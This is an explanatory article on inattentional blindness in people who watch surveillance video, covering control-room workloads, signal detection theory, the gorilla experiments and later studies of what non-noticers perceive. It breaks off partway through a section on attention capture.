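# Inattentional blindness in people who monitor surveillance video

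## What camera operators do, and the ways a visible event can be missed

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice an unexpected object in plain view because attention is on something else. The observer's eyes work normally, and the same person easily sees the object once somebody points it out. In the best-known demonstration, many people who were counting basketball passes in a short film did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Psychologists have studied the effect mainly in laboratories, but it has obvious consequences for any job that consists of noticing things, such as watching surveillance cameras.

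In video surveillance, an operator is someone whose job is to watch camera feeds or handle alerts, which software sends when a feed may show something that needs attention. Inattentional blindness is only one of several reasons operators miss visible events, and telling these reasons apart requires some knowledge of how operators work.

### The control room

*Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) describes the police control room in Dundee, Scotland. About 100 cameras around the city fed a wall of 47 monitors. Some monitors showed four pictures at once, usually of quiet places such as car parks, and others stepped through up to five cameras, holding each for a few seconds. Many cameras also panned automatically along a set path. Two operators worked in front of the wall, and each had a desk monitor, or "spot monitor", where they could call up any single camera.

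Stainer and his co-authors recorded the gaze of two operators for 15 minutes in each of three shifts. Both spent more than 90 per cent of their viewing time on the desk monitor and hardly looked at the wall of screens. The more experienced operator never looked at the wall in the morning and night recordings. The recordings cover only two people and an hour and a half in total, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. It is easier to believe that the operators habitually chose cameras by what they knew of the city and the time of day. They watched nightclubs closely at night but seldom opened those cameras in mid-morning. Luff and Heath (1999), in *Surveying the Scene*, had already found that London Underground staff actively surveyed their stations rather than waiting for something to appear.

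Much of a camera operator's job consists of tasks other than watching the screens. Enfield Council's *Enfield Public Safety Centre (EPSC) Annual performance report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026, describes a London borough's control room where three operators and a supervisor work day and night, with extra people at peak times. They listen to police radio, run a radio scheme for local shops, respond to intruder alarms and to alarms from council staff who work alone, check matches from the police numberplate system, search recordings for evidence, log incidents and report broken cameras. The northern English control room studied in *Behind the Camera* (Baillie, 2019) also took alarm calls from elderly and disabled residents. *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance* (Marois, Lafond and Tremblay, 2026) reports fieldwork at Quebec City's airport, where operators have 60 cameras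 on a video wall and four monitors at the workstation, and answer field calls and write security reports in between watching them.

Researchers still cite figures from 2005 for the number of cameras per operator. According to Stainer and colleagues, a survey of 11 British control rooms found between 27 and 520 cameras per operator, with up to 175 feeds displayed at once. *See no evil*, a review of the psychology of surveillance work by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, cites the same body of research but gives 175 as the largest number of cameras for which one operator was responsible, which contradicts the figure of 520.

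Newer counts are scarce, partly because, as Baillie notes, most control-room studies took place between 1990 and 2005. The best recent figure comes from Enfield, which had 412 street cameras and 1,123 connected cameras of all kinds in 2025–26. With three operators on shift, each has roughly 137 street cameras, or 374 counting all connected cameras, so the upper part of the 2005 range is still realistic for at least one room. The Scottish Government's *Public space CCTV* survey found between 20 and 524 cameras per council area but gives no matching count of operators; one police respondent complained that the number of council operators was falling. Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012), in *Human Factors of CCTV*, found research in which the chance of detecting an incident dropped substantially above 100 cameras per operator.

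### Reported and unreported trouble

Operators and researchers divide the work into reactive and proactive. In reactive work, the operator responds to something already reported. For example, a shop radios in a description of a thief, and the operator finds the person and follows them from camera to camera. A software alert can also start reactive work. In proactive work, the operator looks for trouble that nobody has reported. Enfield Council's *Enfield Public Safety Centre (EPSC) incident update* (2026) reports that on 12 December 2025, operators were watching two men walk along a main road when the pair chased a man on an electric scooter and took the scooter by force. The control room notified the police, and an operator guided them to the suspects.

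The two kinds of search make different demands on attention. In a reactive search the operator has a description to match, but in a proactive one the operator may have almost nothing to go on. Hodgetts and her co-authors mention operators who were told only to "do surveillance" or to "look out for incidents". An operator with such instructions has several half-formed ideas of what trouble looks like (a brewing fight, a pickpocket, someone loitering) and has to decide which streets and people are worth watching.

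The share of incidents that operators find themselves varies considerably. For a British Home Office evaluation, Gill and Spriggs (2005) sent observers into 13 control rooms for 462.5 hours. Operators found 74 per cent of the incidents themselves and outside agencies prompted the rest, though the operators' share ranged from 45 to 93 per cent between rooms. In Enfield, the share that operators found themselves fell from about two thirds in 2023–24 to 49 per cent in 2025–26, which the council attributes to more calls over the police radio. These percentages cover only incidents that operators dealt with. They leave out, for example, a robbery that nobody noticed or reported, so they don't measure what proportion of all incidents operators detect.

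The shift towards reactive work matters for inattentional blindness because a radio call gives the operator a primary task, meaning the task an observer has been given and is attending to when something unexpected appears. While the operator follows a man in a red jacket across four cameras, they are not looking for anything else in those pictures.

Most surveillance pictures, at most moments, show nothing that anyone needs to act on, though the number of incidents recorded depends heavily on what counts as one. Gill and Spriggs counted every occasion on which an operator watched a target for a minute or more, whatever the target was doing, and only a third of these related to an identifiable offence. Enfield logged 11,940 incidents in the year, or 33 a day. Among the ten most common categories, "concern for safety" led, followed by littering and drug paraphernalia, with violence at 4 per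 cent. Even this broad count comes to only 29 incidents per street camera in a year, or about one every twelve or thirteen days. At the low end, a 2016 French estimate by Laurent Mucchielli, cited by Marois and colleagues, suggests that an operator in a local police station might meet one critical incident every four days on average.

### Where a visible event gets lost

When a camera records an assault and the control room does nothing, the recording alone does not show why, and the possible causes need very different remedies. The operators may not have looked at that picture. Someone may have looked at it without noticing the assault, noticed two people grappling and taken it for horseplay, or understood what was happening and not passed it on.

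Operators miss some events because they never look at the picture. With hundreds of cameras per person, this must account for a large share of what they miss, though nobody can count the events, and training in how to pay attention does not help. Gill and Spriggs found that operators concentrated on busy town centres at the expense of quieter places. One residential scheme had 13 per cent of its control room's cameras and produced 7 per cent of the incidents that operators watched. Less may have happened there, but the room layouts suggest neglect as well: one scheme's 148 cameras shared ten monitors, and two others had a separate monitoring station that stood empty when the room was short of staff. Fixed cameras fared worst. In three control rooms, operators spotted 17 incidents live on them in over 108 hours, while rooms with steerable cameras averaged more than 100 in 48 hours. One operator,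 who had little time for the smaller towns on weekend nights, was reassured that their cameras "are always recorded".

**Looking without noticing.** Three terms belong here, and writers often run them together.

Inattentional blindness occurs when people fail to notice something unexpected because their attention is on something else. For example, an operator following a suspected shoplifter through a crowded precinct may keep the suspect in frame but not notice an elderly man fall to the pavement a few metres away in the same picture.

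Change blindness is the failure to notice that something in a scene differs from how it was a moment before. For example, a wall monitor shows a station entrance with a rucksack beside a bench, switches through four other cameras and returns to the entrance, where the rucksack is now gone. Neither picture is unusual alone, so the operator can notice the change only by comparing them. The movement of someone lifting the bag might have drawn the operator's eye, but it happened while the monitor was showing another camera. Monitors that cycle through cameras, as some in Dundee do, produce such gaps all day.

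"Looked but failed to see" comes from research on road accidents, where the typical case is a driver who looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out in front of it. The phrase describes an outcome, whatever its cause. In a control room, an operator checking car parks for thieves might open the right camera, look straight at a man trying one door handle after another, and move on. This is a poor fit for inattentional blindness because the operator was looking for exactly this kind of event. The glance may have been too short, or fifty empty car parks may have led the operator to expect another. Inattentional blindness does explain other "looked but failed to see" errors, so the categories overlap. However, these errors require that the person looked towards the thing, while someone can be inattentionally blind to an object in plain view that their eyes never landed on.

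**Noticing without understanding.** Few actions are suspicious in themselves. Hodgetts and her co-authors point out that looking around widely is natural in a shopping centre but strange in the queue at an airport screening desk. Operators often need local knowledge to interpret what they see. One told Gill and Spriggs's team that police officers in the room had identified a particular bench as the place where pimps sat. Without that information, the operator said, "we could just think they were anybody and ignore them", even though the people on the bench were in plain view.

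**Noticing without reporting.** Operators may notice an event but not report it. Those in the Home Office evaluation passed on information about roughly a fifth of the incidents they watched, and reported a quarter of the crime-related ones to the police. They did not pass on information about someone trying to break into a metal shed or a man wielding a knife in a bar. Some reasons were practical. Operators in rooms without a police radio had to telephone, sometimes on the public emergency number, where their calls had no priority, and police staff reprimanded some operators for using the direct line. Other operators resented close questioning about what they had seen. The number of incidents they reported therefore greatly understates how many they noticed.

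### Scoring detection

A person who misses half of all thefts may be bad at recognising theft, or may recognise it well and hold back until certain. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. It sorts every judgement by what was there and what the observer said. Saying "yes" to a real target is a hit, and saying "no" to one is a miss. Saying "yes" when there is no target is a false alarm, and saying "no" then is a correct rejection. Let H be the share of targets that the observer hits and FA the share of non-targets that bring a false alarm. Then:

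d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the observer tells target from no target, regardless of how readily they say yes. An observer with a d′ of zero is guessing. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes, and a positive value means they are reluctant to say yes.

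Three hypothetical operators each judge 1,000 clips that show a theft and 1,000 that don't. Operator A flags 840 of the clips with a theft and 160 of those without, so d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −½(1 − 1) = 0. The other two each flag only 500 of the thefts.

| Operator | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.023 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

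B and C miss the same number of thefts, but B can tell theft from shopping as well as A can and is merely cautious. If both lowered their criterion to zero, the neutral point, B would catch 84 per cent of thefts, with false alarms on 16 per cent of harmless clips. C would catch only 69 per cent, with false alarms on 31 per cent. Much of the argument over why detection falls during a long watch, and why people miss more targets when targets are rare, is about whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed.

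The hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate are both hard to measure in a working control room. Live footage is not divided into clips that can be counted as trials, and nobody knows how many thefts went unseen, so the total needed to calculate H is unknown. In research on inattentional blindness, observers start to expect the unexpected object after seeing it about once, so researchers usually use the noticing rate, the share of observers who report the object, often without a false-alarm rate. From a low noticing rate alone, they cannot tell whether people saw nothing or saw something but were not sure enough to mention it.

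## The gorilla experiment and what people who miss the gorilla still perceive

The gorilla film came out of a line of experiments that began in the 1970s. In nearly all of them, the experimenter gives people a task, lets something unexpected happen while they do it, and then asks what they saw. Psychologists still disagree about what it means when people say they saw nothing.

### Overlaid films and a flashed cross

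In 1975 Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen showed 24 people two films at once, using a half-silvered mirror to lay one picture over the other. One film showed two people playing a hand-slapping game, and the other showed three men moving around and passing a basketball. The observers had to follow one game and press a button at each slap or pass, which they did easily even though both games filled the same part of the screen.

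The last four trials also included odd events: the hand players stopped and shook hands, the basketball disappeared while its players mimed throwing it for 20 seconds, the hand players passed a small ball back and forth, and women replaced the three men for a while. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) recounts that only one observer mentioned the handshake unprompted, and three more mentioned it when questioned. Nobody spontaneously reported the missing ball. Half of the observers gave no sign of having seen any of the four events.

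Neisser's group then overlaid films of two basketball games, one with players in black and one with players in white. They added a third film, in which a woman carrying an open umbrella walked across the picture for about four seconds. Only 6 of 28 observers reported her, even when the experimenter asked directly. Among people who had practised the task on two earlier trials, 48 per cent noticed her. People who watched the film without a task always noticed her, so she was not hard to see.

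In a 1998 book, Arien Mack and Irvin Rock described experiments with a much simpler display. A large cross appeared on a screen, typically for about a fifth of a second, and people judged which of its two arms was longer. On the fourth trial an unexpected object appeared along with the cross, and the experimenter then asked whether they had seen anything else. In the next trial, people judged the cross again but now suspected that something else might appear. In the last, they ignored the cross and just looked for the object. Mack and Rock measured inattentional blindness by how much more often people noticed the object in the last trial than in the fourth.

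About a quarter of people missed the object when they were looking at the cross and the object appeared slightly to one side. About three quarters missed it when the cross was off to the side and the object appeared exactly where they were looking. People can therefore look directly at something without noticing it, so gaze recordings like those from the Dundee control room show where operators looked but not what they noticed. People did notice a few meaningful things, such as a smiley face or their own name, but not their name with one letter changed.

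Both methods left room for doubt. Mack and Rock's objects were simple and vanished almost at once. The people in the overlaid films looked transparent and walked through each other, which might have been why viewers missed the woman with the umbrella. In 1993 Stoffregen and colleagues filmed the players and the woman together with one ordinary camera, and only 3 of 20 people noticed her. However, their film showed a whole basketball court, which made her much smaller on the screen, so the result cannot be fairly compared with those from the earlier films.

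### The gorilla film

To test the effect of the strange look of transparent video, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris filmed transparent and opaque versions with the same actors in the same place. Each of their four films lasted 75 seconds and showed two teams of three, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs in front of a row of lifts. After about 45 seconds, either a tall woman with an open umbrella or a shorter woman in a full gorilla suit took five seconds to walk across the scene. For the transparent films, Simons and Chabris overlaid separate recordings of the two teams and the walker. For the opaque films, all seven people performed together in front of one camera and blocked one another from view, as in ordinary video.

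Each observer followed either the white team or the black team. Those with the easy task counted the team's passes, and those with the hard task kept separate counts of bounce passes and aerial passes. The two kinds of film, two unexpected events, two teams and two tasks made 16 conditions. Simons and Chabris tested 228 people, almost all students, and discarded the data of 36, mostly because those participants already knew about the effect, had lost count or had not recorded their count properly. That left 192 people, 12 in each condition, each of whom saw only one film.

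Overall, 46 per cent of them missed the unexpected event. The noticing rates in each condition, in per cent, were:

| Film and unexpected event | Easy count, white team | Easy count, black team | Hard count, white team | Hard count, black team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, umbrella woman | 58 | 92 | 33 | 42 |
| Transparent, gorilla | 8 | 67 | 8 | 25 |
| Opaque, umbrella woman | 100 | 58 | 83 | 58 |
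| Opaque, gorilla | 42 | 83 | 50 | 58 |

Later papers quote gorilla noticing rates of 8 per cent for people who followed the white team and 67 per cent for those who followed the black team. Both figures come from the transparent film with the easy count. The opaque film, which is much closer to what a security camera records, gave 42 and 83 per cent with the same task. Each group had only 12 people, so the 8 per cent is one person and the 42 per cent is five. Five out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 72 per cent.

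Comparisons that pool several groups are more reliable. People noticed the unexpected event more often in the opaque films (67 per cent) than in the transparent ones (42 per cent). The transparent images had therefore made the effect larger in the early studies, but a third of people still missed the event in ordinary video. Only 41 of 96 people noticed the gorilla, while 63 of 96 noticed the umbrella woman. The gorilla was black, and 58 per cent of those following the black team noticed it, compared with 27 per cent of those following the white team. The choice of team made little difference for the umbrella woman, who wore pale colours unlike either team's. Simons and Chabris concluded that people more easily notice things that look like what they are attending to, but acknowledged that the results would also fit if people tend to miss things that look like what they are ignoring.

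The hard count lowered the noticing rate from 64 to 45 per cent, but most of that drop came from the transparent films, where the rate fell from 56 to 27 per cent. In the opaque films, which are more like ordinary video, it fell from 71 to 62 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that a harder task makes people miss more in ordinary video. People who noticed the event counted almost as accurately as those who missed it, so they did not notice it mainly by neglecting their task.

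Simons and Chabris also made an opaque film in which the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera, thumped its chest and walked off after nine seconds on screen. This version later became famous. They tested it on only 12 people, and six noticed the gorilla.

### A fight beside the path

People who count basketball passes in an experiment are not expecting trouble and have no duty to report it. Chabris, Simons and two students later staged an event closer to what a police officer or camera operator might miss. They based it on the case of Conley, a police officer who ran past a beating at night and later said he had not seen it.

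*If You Can't Notice a Gorilla in Plain Sight*, Chabris and Simons's own account in Discover, describes an experiment in which each volunteer jogged behind an experimenter and counted how many times he touched his hat. Along the route, two students pretended to beat up a third. The fight was about 8 metres from the path and, according to a University of Illinois news release, involved kicking, punching, yelling and coughing. At night 65 per cent of the joggers missed it, and in daylight 44 per cent did.

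Darkness probably hid the fight from some people, so the daylight figure is better evidence of inattention than the night-time one. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, a review of research on witnesses, reports that the daylight noticing rate rose from 56 to 72 per cent when the researchers dropped the counting task. Counting seems to have caused some of the misses, but more than a quarter of joggers missed the fight even when they weren't counting. They were still running behind someone, and some may never have looked towards the fight. The gorilla, by contrast, walked through the area that observers had to watch, and several times crossed the path of a ball or a player.

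### What a "no" can mean

The usual explanation of these results is that people whose attention is elsewhere never consciously see the object. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual attention, proposed in 1999 that they may instead see it and forget it before anyone asks, which he called "inattentional amnesia". The Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing* likens the idea to George Sperling's experiments on memory, in which people glimpsed a grid of letters and evidently saw more of them than they could remember long enough to name. People may also see something, remember it, and say no because they are unsure what they saw or doubt that it counts as unusual.

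Part of the evidence against forgetting as an explanation comes from Becklen and Cervone (1983), who varied when the umbrella film ended. When it ran to the end, 35 per cent of observers reported the woman. When it stopped as soon as she had left the picture, 33 per cent did, so asking sooner made little difference. When it stopped with her halfway across, only 7 per cent reported her, even though she was in the last image they saw. These observers could accurately describe the scene, including where the players were standing. Neisser and a colleague also interrupted the film while she was on screen and had people choose between a picture of her and one of a boy with a soda can. After correcting for guessing, they estimated that 30 per cent had noticed her, about the same as in ordinary interviews.

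If people did forget the umbrella woman, they forgot her almost as soon as they saw her. Simons and Chabris also report that people who had missed the event were astonished when they watched the film again, and some exclaimed, "I missed that?!" Someone who had seen a gorilla and forgotten it would presumably be less surprised.

Simons and Chabris also argued against the forgetting account by comparing their results with those of a separate experiment. In that experiment, a woman carrying a basketball asked a passer-by for directions, and a group of people walked between them and secretly took the ball. Few passers-by mentioned that it was gone, but when the researchers asked about the ball, most of the others remembered it and could describe its unusual colours. By contrast, none of the 88 people who missed the gorilla or the umbrella woman remembered anything when asked about it by name.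 Simons and Chabris conceded that experiments may never settle the question, because a defender of the forgetting account can always say that the test came too late.

This evidence does not rule out that some people noticed something but were reluctant to report it. Simons and Chabris asked up to four questions, starting with whether the person had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) walk across the screen. Only one person who said no to the first question said yes to a later one. The others may have kept saying no because they had seen nothing, or because they had a vague impression, said no at first, and did not want to contradict themselves a few seconds later.

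### Making people guess

To measure this reluctance, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) ran five online experiments with more than 25,000 people in total, reported in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. After the usual yes-or-no question, everyone, including the people who had just denied noticing anything (the "non-noticers"), had to guess something about the object, such as which side it had been on. In three of the experiments, some people saw no extra object but answered the same questions, which gave the researchers a false-alarm rate that earlier studies had lacked.

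The first experiment used Mack and Rock's cross. On the fourth trial, a vertical red line appeared near the left or right edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of 374 people, 107 (28.6 per cent) said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them about the red line and asked which side it was on. About half would have been right by guessing, but 63.6 per cent of the non-noticers named the correct side. That corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of 0.51, where zero means guessing. In the second experiment, the line was either red or blue, and 58.5 per cent of non-noticers named the right colour.

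An unexpected object can surprise someone only once, so each person gave a single answer. Nartker and colleagues pooled these answers and analysed them as though they came from one observer. Their results therefore can't show whether any particular person who picked the correct side had glimpsed the line or guessed.

The third experiment added a confidence rating. Of the 1,634 non-noticers, 204 were "highly confident" that they had noticed nothing, and even this group located the line better than chance, with a d′ of 0.34. That result is shaky, because the 601 people who were one step less confident had a d′ of only 0.05, indistinguishable from guessing, when one would expect them to do better. Together, the two groups got the side right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the non-noticers who had little confidence in their "no". Most of the non-noticers' sensitivity to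 the line therefore seems to come from people who weren't sure they had seen nothing.

The fourth and fifth experiments are more relevant to video because the unexpected shape moved and stayed visible for five seconds. People watched squares moving inside a box for 17 seconds and counted how often those of one colour bounced off the walls. In the fourth experiment, the squares and the unexpected shape were all black or white. The researchers suspected that this had distorted people's guesses about the shape's colour, so in the fifth experiment everyone counted the white squares and the unexpected shape was orange or green. After exclusions, the fifth experiment had 10,830 participants, which Nartker and colleagues believe is the largest single sample ever collected on inattentional blindness.

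Three quarters of these participants saw the extra shape, and 71 per cent of them said they had noticed something new. Among the quarter who saw no extra shape, 7.2 per cent also said yes. Before calculating, the researchers added 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), a standard correction that keeps any of them from being zero. This leaves H at 0.71 and makes FA 0.073. The function z then gives 0.55 and −1.45, so:

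d′ = 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.0

c = −½[0.55 + (−1.45)] = 0.45

The positive criterion means that people were reluctant to say yes. Their sensitivity is the same as that of the hypothetical operators A and B, and their criterion lies about midway between A's neutral one and B's very cautious one. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, 16 per cent of those shown the shape would have said no, instead of 29 per cent. By this calculation, reluctance accounts for nearly half of the misses. But a neutral criterion would also have raised the false-alarm rate from 7 to 16 per cent, so the calculation doesn't show that nearly half of the non-noticers had really seen the shape.

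The guesses in the fifth experiment suggest that non-noticers perceived little of the shape. Their d′ was 0.23 for whether it was a circle or a triangle and 0.12 for whether it was orange or green. This means about 55 per cent got the shape right and about 52 per cent the colour, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They did no better than chance at saying which side of the box it had been on.

### The reviewers' objections

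The paper's two reviewers, whose comments eLife published alongside it, were not persuaded that it overturns much. One estimated how far yes-or-no questions exaggerate inattentional blindness. In the first experiment, 39 non-noticers chose the wrong side, so presumably about 39 of the 68 who chose the correct side were also guessing. Counting the remaining 29, who may have seen something, as noticers lowers the miss rate from 28.6 to 20.9 per cent. The same calculation for the other experiments gave reductions of between about 1 and 8 percentage points. The largest was in the fourth experiment, which had the colour problem, and the reduction in the fifth was only about 1.4 points. On this view, inattentional blindness is real but slightly less common than researchers had thought.

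In their reply, Nartker and colleagues rejected the assumption that each person either saw the object or did not. Suppose someone picks the correct one of two options 70 per cent of the time. They might see the object perfectly on 40 per cent of trials and guess on the other 60 per cent, getting half of those right. Or they might get weak, noisy information on every trial, in which case it makes no sense to count the trials on which they "saw" it. Signal detection theory, which has long been successful in perception research, is based on the second account. Simons, who took no part in the new work, also said in The Transmitter's *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests* that awareness is not all-or-nothing.

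The same reviewer doubted the result for the most confident non-noticers. Eighteen of the 204 said they were highly confident that they had noticed nothing and highly confident about which side the line had been on, and 14 of them were right about the side. The reviewer suspected that these people had misread the confidence scale and that the result would vanish without them. The researchers replied that people who said yes should then have misread the scale too, but only 28 of the 2,677 highly confident noticers gave the lowest confidence rating for the side. They also compared the pair of answers to those of a radiologist who is 95 per cent sure that a scan shows no tumour and certain that any tumour there might be is not malignant. The analogy shows that the two answers can be consistent, but few people seem likely to reason this way about a line they believe they didn't see. The next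 most confident group was at chance, so this result deserves little weight.

None of the five experiments included a trial in which people looked for the object with no other task, so the reviewer pointed out that some non-noticers may have missed it for reasons other than inattention. That worry is reasonable for a thin line shown for a fifth of a second to people using their own computers at home but, as the researchers replied, much less so for a bright orange shape that stays on screen for five seconds.

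The other reviewer objected that many earlier studies, including the gorilla experiment, had asked more than one question. Nartker and colleagues replied that most of the extra questions were also yes-or-no questions, so people reluctant to say yes could answer no to those too. Their argument is better, because repeating a question in more specific words doesn't measure how much evidence a person needs before saying yes.

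The reviewer also asked whether the guesses might reflect unconscious processing, as when people deny seeing a briefly flashed word but still guess above chance about it. The researchers accepted that this was possible but think faint awareness of the object is more likely. They call that claim tentative and secondary to their finding that people retain information about the object.

Ronald Rensink, a vision scientist at the University of British Columbia, instead attributes the misses mostly to a failure of perception, with memory playing a smaller part. His 2025 conference abstract, *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, describes an experiment in which people tracked moving items while another item briefly appeared on half of 300 trials. The item appeared so often that people could hardly fail to expect it, so they should almost always have seen it if surprise caused the misses.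 Rensink concluded that the misses came from a lack of attention instead. The extra item was also a cue, such as an arrow, which let him compare the effects of cues that people reported seeing with those of cues they didn't. The effects differed, whereas they should have been alike if people had briefly seen the unreported cues and then forgotten them.

Rensink and Nartker's group agree that the visual system processes some information about objects that people say they missed, but they disagree about whether any of that processing is conscious. The abstract gives no noticing rates, so readers can't use it to check the size of the reluctance that Nartker's group measured. The group's evidence for a cautious criterion is strong and comes from three experiments. Their evidence that non-noticers retain something useful is much weaker for moving objects than for a line flashed beside a cross.

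### Why this matters less in a control room

The experimenters could detect these traces only because they knew that an object had appeared, told people about it, and immediately asked them to choose between two answers. An operator has to speak up unprompted. If a man collapses at the edge of the picture while an operator is following a shoplifter, nobody asks the operator whether the man fell on the left or the right. A faint impression that would have made a guess slightly better than chance therefore doesn't lead to a radio call.

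Even a prompt might not help much. In the fifth experiment, which resembled video monitoring more closely than the flashed cross did, people who missed the shape could not say which side of the display it had been on. An operator needs the location most, to turn a camera or direct a police officer. If somebody phones later to report the collapse, staff can learn far more by replaying the recording than by asking the operator to guess.

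Reluctance to report is a more practical problem because managers can do something about it. An operator with a half-formed impression of trouble can call up the camera and look again, which takes a few seconds, but telling the police risks embarrassment. The British operators whom police staff reprimanded for using the direct line had good reason to wait until they were certain. Managers who welcome uncertain reports would probably hear about more real events, along with more false alarms, but not about events that left the operator with no impression at all.

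## What makes an unexpected object noticed

In the gorilla films, people who counted the black team's passes noticed the black gorilla about twice as often as those who counted the white team's. Both groups watched the same films, but their different tasks gave them different attentional sets. An attentional set is the features or kinds of event that an observer is prepared to pick out because of their instructions, goals and expectations. For example, an operator searching for a man in a red jacket has a set for red clothing.

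### Likeness to the attended objects

The gorilla differed from the players in shape and movement as well as colour, so it is hard to tell from the film which features matter. In 2001 Steven Most, Daniel Simons and colleagues used a simpler display. People watched black and white shapes drift around a computer screen and counted how often the shapes of one colour bounced off its edges. While they counted, an unexpected cross moved across the screen. People noticed the cross more often when it was more like the shapes they were counting and less like the shapes they were ignoring.

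In another of these experiments, the cross was bright red. Nothing else on the screen had its colour or shape, and it stayed in view for five seconds, but nearly 30 per cent of people missed it.

Likeness had a strong effect in a much larger online study, *The visible gorilla* (Wallisch, Mackey and colleagues, 2023). People counted how often moving dots of one colour crossed a line while an unexpected triangle moved through the display. In the experiment that varied the triangle's colour, 61 per cent noticed it when it matched the dots they were counting, and 23 per cent when it matched the dots they were ignoring (averaged across all triangle speeds). People noticed black and white triangles equally often, so neither colour was easier to see in itself.

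### Difficulty of the primary task

It is surprisingly hard to find clean evidence that a harder task leaves less attention for anything else. In the gorilla experiment, the harder count made little difference in ordinary video. Wallisch and colleagues ran their dot-counting task twice, with different people, and the dots moved 50 per cent faster the second time. Among people counting dots of a different colour from the triangle, 75 per cent noticed the fastest triangle in the easier version and 48 per cent in the harder one. When the triangle moved at about the speed of the dots, 21 per cent noticed it in the easier version and 9 per cent in the harder one.

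Wallisch and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to difficulty, but the two versions also differed in other ways. The triangle's path was shorter in the harder version, so the fastest triangle was visible for 0.42 seconds instead of 0.75. The researchers also mention a disputed claim that the online workers they recruited had become less reliable.

Matias and colleagues pooled the published experiments in 2022 and found that people miss unexpected objects more often when the primary task is visually demanding, for instance because the items are hard to tell apart. They found no clear effect of giving people more to hold in memory.

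Some people notice an unexpected object while others doing the same task don't. *The influence of attention set working memory capacity and expectations* (Kreitz, Furley and colleagues, 2015) calls the evidence that cognitive differences explain this "ambiguous". Managers therefore have little reason to think a test of memory or attention would identify the operators who notice more.

### Distance from the attended place

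Whether people notice an unexpected object depends partly on its distance from where they are attending, which may not be where they are looking, as Mack and Rock's experiments with the cross showed. In 2000, Most and colleagues tested moving objects that stayed on screen longer than Mack and Rock's, and found that distance still affected who noticed but could not fully explain it.

Where an unexpected object appears can have only a small effect on whether people notice it. In *Now or never*, Wood and Simons (2019) had people count how often four white or four black shapes bounced off the edges of a display. During the third 15-second trial, a grey cross drifted across the middle. Counting bounces draws attention to the edges, so a cross that first appears there should be easier to notice. With 756 people, 48 per cent noticed a cross that appeared at an edge and 42 per cent noticed one that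 appeared further in, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the display fit in a browser window, so the study provides little evidence about events on the far side of a large picture.

### Time in view

Wood and Simons mainly wanted to know whether people would notice the cross eventually if it stayed on screen for long enough. They varied its time in view in three experiments and found these noticing rates, in per cent:

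| Experiment | 1.5 seconds | 2.67 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (283 people, grey cross) | not tested | 38 | 44 |
| 2 (756 people, grey cross) | 41 | 43 | 49 |
| 3 (488 people, coloured cross) | 62 | not tested | 65 |

Experiment 3 counted everyone who said they had noticed something new. The other two experiments also required people to name the cross's shape or colour correctly, so Experiment 3's higher noticing rates are not comparable with theirs. Within each experiment, keeping the cross in view more than three times as long raised the noticing rate by at most 8 percentage points.

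The researchers also asked people to mark where they had first noticed the cross. Between 70 and 85 per cent of those who had noticed it chose the side of the display where it appeared, so most people noticed the cross soon after it appeared or not at all. Extra time did not help them describe it either. In the third experiment, 88 per cent of those who noticed the cross named its shape correctly, whether they had 1.5 or 5 seconds to see it.

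Some earlier results, however, suggest that people are more likely to notice an object that stays on screen longer. When Becklen and Cervone stopped the umbrella film halfway through the woman's walk, far fewer people reported her. Wood and Simons suggest that the second half of the film may instead have shown her more clearly or in a better position. In 2016 Kreitz and colleagues found that people noticed a slow object, which stayed on screen longer, more often than a fast one. The extra time may have helped because the object travelled beside a line that people were watching, so it was always close to the focus of their attention.

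The longest exposure was 50 seconds, in a study published in 1959 by A. D. Cornell, who was interested in how people respond to apparently paranormal events. He put on a sheet and walked back and forth across a cinema stage while a trailer was playing, and 32 per cent of the audience did not report seeing the "ghost". Just over half of those who did report it had seen it within the first five seconds, judging by which part of the walk they described. Longer exposure therefore helped, but with sharply diminishing returns, since roughly a third of the audience noticed the ghost in the first five seconds and another third in the remaining 45. Some of the later noticing may also have come from the ghost turning round and crossing again, which gave people a new chance to see it.

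Wood and Simons warn that their findings may not apply to real video or to much longer exposures. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with an object that stays in view for ten minutes, as an abandoned bag might.

### The attention-capture debate

*Surprise capture and inattentional blindness* (Horstmann and Ansorge, 2016) summarises earlier research as showing that people usually miss a new object unless it resembles the target of their task or is physically conspicuous. The red cross shows that conspicuousness isn't always enough. In a pilot for Wood and Simons's third experiment, by contrast, more than 90 per cent of people noticed vividly coloured crosses, and the researchers had to dull the colours to get a useful number of misses.

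Attention capture occurs when a stimulus draws the attention of someone who was not looking for it. Psychologists have argued for more than 30 years about when this happens. They mostly study it by measuring how much a distracting item slows people down over hundreds of trials, without asking whether anyone noticed the item, so the results are only indirect evidence about inattentional blindness.

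**Capture by salience.** *35+ years of the additional singleton task* (Theeuwes, 2026) describes an experiment in which people search for a green diamond among green circles and report whether the line inside it is horizontal or vertical. On some trials, one of the circles is red. People know the red circle is never the target, but it slows them by about 20 to 30 milliseconds, even after 2,000 trials.

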